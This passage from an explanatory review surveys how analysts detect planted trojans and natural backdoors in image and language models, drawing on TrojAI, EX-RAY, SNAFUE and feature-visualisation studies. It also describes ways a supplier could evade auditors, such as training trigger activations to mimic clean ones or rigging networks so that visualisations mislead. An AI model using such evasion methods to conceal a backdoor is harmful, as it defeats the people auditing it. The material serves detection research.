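If the detection rates were those from round 2 for polygons ($r = 198/276$ and $q = 19/552$) and only one network in 1,000 were trojaned, only about 2% of alarms would be correct. A company that screens many downloaded networks would therefore need other evidence before accusing anyone.

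Reviewing a scanner's alarms is most useful for large triggers, which scanners can find only by allowing many false alarms. One trojan made a network label pictures that combined a car and an aeroplane as "bird". The scanner ABS flagged all five networks with trojans of this type, but also all 20 clean ones. EX-RAY's review kept the five correct alarms and removed 16 of the false ones.

### Where appearance and overlap mislead

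*EX-RAY* describes one false positive and one false negative. In a clean network, two signs were so alike that almost any small disturbance switched the classification from one to the other. The trigger that ABS found didn't resemble either symbol, so its mask didn't match the difference between the classes, and EX-RAY classified it as planted. In a trojaned network, the main difference between the two classes was a red or white border, and the planted trigger happened to be a red polygon, so EX-RAY classified it as natural.

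Attackers can also try to cause the second mistake. The developers trained a network so that images with the trigger produced activations like those of ordinary images from the target class. Under the strongest version of this attack that left the network usable, EX-RAY and ABS together still flagged the trojaned network, but also flagged 13 of 20 clean ones. The attack lowered the trojaned network's accuracy from 89% to 82%.

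Natural triggers often look like parts of the target class, so people who judge a trigger by its appearance, taking a recognisable object as deliberate and a noisy pattern as accidental, may make similar mistakes. In a clean ImageNet network, a patch of 25 by 25 pixels showing the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird, caused 78% of hummingbird images to be classified as juncos. Other natural triggers resembled deer antlers and a pair of jeans.

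A planted trigger can look like noise after an analyst reconstructs it. In the survey by Casper and colleagues, TABOR's reconstructions looked much like noise even when the original triggers were easy to recognise. Some attackers also plant irregular patterns on purpose. A readable trigger is easier to describe and test, but its readability is weak evidence about who, if anyone, planted it.

### Replacing the pattern with a real object

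A recovered patch may look like a cat even though the network is responding to a fine pattern in the fur that no one notices. An analyst can check this by replacing the patch with an ordinary picture of a cat. If the picture has the same effect, the analyst has found something that people can recognise and that controls the network.

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) introduced SNAFUE to automate this kind of check. Casper and colleagues describe the version they used as follows:

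1. An image generator produces ten synthetic patches that push the network towards the target label.
2. The network processes these patches and a large collection of natural ones, and the method compares their activations in the last layer before the output.
3. The method keeps the 300 natural patches that are most similar to the synthetic ones. It excludes any for which the target is among the network's ten most probable labels, since a picture of the target itself would reveal nothing new.
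4. It pastes each natural patch into 50 photographs of the class under attack and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability most.

With this method, Casper and colleagues found that adding a picture of a cat to an image of an envelope makes the network label it a carton, and adding a picture of a young child to an image of a tandem makes it label the tandem a tricycle. They attribute both errors to biases in the training data. In another case, pictures of black and white birds caused the network to output "killer whale". Seeing several of these birds together suggests that their colouring matters more than the fact that they are birds, which a single synthetic patch might not make clear.

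They also ran SNAFUE on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tended to confuse. Of the 50,000 natural patches it selected, 6.9% worked on at least half of the photographs. For comparison, they cut patches from photographs of the target class and screened them the same way, and 10.4% of these worked on at least half. Natural patches did much worse between unrelated classes. In 100 attempts to make the network classify clothing as traffic-related objects, the synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, but only one of 1,000 natural patches did.

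A failed replacement is weak evidence that the readable part was irrelevant, because the analyst may have chosen the wrong picture of a cat, and even a picture of the target often fails. A successful replacement is more informative but still inconclusive. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary photographs also contain predictive patterns that people overlook, so a real photograph of a cat may contain the same fur pattern as the synthetic patch. A line drawing or a blurred photograph would be a better test of whether the network responds to the cat or to the fur pattern, because it keeps the cat recognizable and removes most of the fine detail.

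In the final report on TrojAI, Reese and colleagues used a simpler check on networks that classify traffic signs. They replaced an optimised patch with a black patch, random noise or an unfamiliar sign of the same size. When the patches were as small as the planted triggers, the noise and the unfamiliar sign almost always changed fewer than 10% of the answers. Black patches sometimes changed more, but the optimised patches always changed the most. So the effect usually depended on the content of the patch, not just on covering part of the sign.

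### Changing the search, the method or the network

An analyst can look for artefacts by repeating the recovery with one thing changed. No single change is conclusive:

| What the analyst changes | What it suggests if the pattern disappears | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The random starting point of the search | One search produced the pattern by chance | Many different triggers may work, and each search may find another |
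| The recovery method | The first method added the pattern | The second method may be unable to produce it, as a patch search can't produce a style |
| The network, for a clean one | The pattern depends on something specific to the suspect network | The clean network may also differ in its ordinary training |
| The network, for one with random weights | Training created the pattern | Training creates natural backdoors as well as trojans |

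Reese and colleagues searched for patches of several sizes and positions on the traffic sign networks, starting five times from different random values. For small patches in the background, the median attempt typically changed fewer than 20% of the answers, but for some networks individual attempts changed far more. An analyst who searches only once could easily miss a weakness or mistake a lucky result for a typical one.

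The same experiment included both clean and trojaned networks. In the trojaned networks, Reese and colleagues examined the small patches on the sign that changed more than 80% of the answers. Of those that attacked a class with a planted trigger, 73% led to the same label as that trigger, and most of these also looked like the trigger. After excluding patches that shared a label with a planted trigger, they found similar results in the clean and trojaned networks. The remaining patches worked less often than the planted triggers, which the designers had built to succeed almost every time.

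That difference suggests success rate as another test, but the test works only if the attacker aimed for a high rate. The fork and chair triggers that Casper and colleagues planted worked on fewer than a third of images, much less often than the best natural patches, so an analyst who dismissed every weak trigger as natural would miss them.

Comparing the network with a clean one helped in the 2024 competition, where both entries that did this identified all four secret triggers. A network with random weights is a cruder control, but it can show when a measure would give anything a good score. For example, automated interpretability scores did not reliably distinguish trained language models from random ones.

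For language models, an analyst can also use a false trigger, a harmless word that resembles the real trigger in some relevant way. Reese and colleagues tested a model that answers questions about a text and contains a trojan triggered by "playfully". They trained sparse autoencoders on this model and on a clean one, then compared which features were active on neutral words, such as the name of a city, with and without "playfully" nearby. As a control, they repeated the comparison with "talkative", which is about as common.

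In several layers, the trigger seemed to change the active features more in the trojaned model than in the clean one. But the same difference appeared in a control that compared harmless texts with one another, so the researchers could not attribute it to the trojan.

Another experiment used a false trigger to check what linear probes had learned. Researchers trained the probes to recognise from a model's activations when a trojan was active. Probes on the first layer seemed to work well, but only because they could recognise the trigger's last word. When the clean texts ended in the same word, these probes did no better than chance. Probes on later layers still performed well, usually reaching their best level after about four layers, so they were detecting more than that word. This method needs examples of the trigger, so it can't find an unknown one.

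### When the picture does not match the behaviour

Many of these checks use synthesised pictures, and Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested how reliable such pictures are. They built networks designed to make feature visualisation, the method that synthesises an image to excite a neuron, misleading. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthesised images with 99.49% accuracy. When the input is a photograph of a feather, an altered feather neuron responds as it did originally. When the input comes from feature visualisation, the neuron responds to something else, so the resulting picture can show a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. Altering every output neuron lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

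In another network, researchers made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy. Someone who supplies a trojaned network and knows the auditor's method in advance could use such tricks to mislead the auditor.

Geirhos and colleagues then checked an ordinary network that nobody had altered. If a synthesised picture of a cat shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats do. They measured the similarity of the activations, $\rho$, by rank correlation and scaled it as

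$$\frac{\rho_{\text{picture}}-\rho_{\text{other}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{picture}}$ compares the synthesised picture with photographs of its own class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ compares photographs from one class with each other, and $\rho_{\text{other}}$ compares photographs from different classes. For a synthesised picture of a cat, a score of 1 means it is as similar to photographs of cats as they are to each other, and a score of 0 means it is no more similar to them than a photograph of an aeroplane is. The score was close to zero through the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers and rose only in the last third.

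They also proved a limit on the accuracy such pictures can guarantee. If a unit's activation always lies between $a$ and $b$, an analyst can guess the midpoint for any image and be wrong by at most $(b-a)/2$. Seeing the two images that produce these extremes cannot guarantee a smaller error on other images without strong extra knowledge about the unit, because very different units can share the same extremes. Zimmermann and colleagues found this problem in practice, when human participants who had studied the most extreme images struggled with less extreme ones.

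The proof concerns the worst case, and people often do better. In several experiments, participants used synthetic images to predict activations or recognise planted triggers well above chance. The comparison with photographs is also less relevant to trojans, because a planted trigger may take a path through the network that ordinary photographs never use. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis. An investigator who suspects a trojan would therefore use the picture to suggest a trigger, then test it by adding the suspected object to new images and measuring the network's response.

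### False alarms that many detectors share

In TrojAI, independent teams judged the same networks. Reese and colleagues took each team's best entry and counted the clean networks that at least half of the teams had misjudged. Across the first 12 rounds, these made up 126 of the 1,730 clean test networks, or about 7%. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine of the rounds and at most 3% in the other three. An individual detector's false alarm rate can be higher or lower, because the count includes only mistakes that many teams shared.

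Shared mistakes suggest that something about these networks makes them hard for detectors in general to classify. In some rounds, the networks had undergone stronger adversarial training, which makes a network more resistant to small malicious changes. This is surprising because, according to *EX-RAY*, the organisers had introduced adversarial training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers. In round 5, half of the 36 networks were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets. Neither pattern held in every round, and Reese and colleagues did not test whether adversarial training or the choice of data caused the mistakes, or show that all these networks contain natural backdoors.

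Combining several teams' detectors worked better than using one team's in both rounds where Reese and colleagues tried it. But agreement between detectors is less reassuring when they tend to fail on the same networks, so an analyst should not count three alarms as three independent pieces of evidence.

Over the programme, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the networks grew. Methods that look for statistical irregularities in the weights were faster and worked best on small networks when trusted examples were available for comparison. Both needed substantial changes to move from images to text. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea. Microsoft's 2026 scanner avoids part of this problem by searching only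 text the model has memorised, though its test on 13 clean models was too small to establish a low false alarm rate.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that some planted backdoors can't be reliably detected from the finished network, even by someone who can read all its weights, so better detectors won't catch every trojan.
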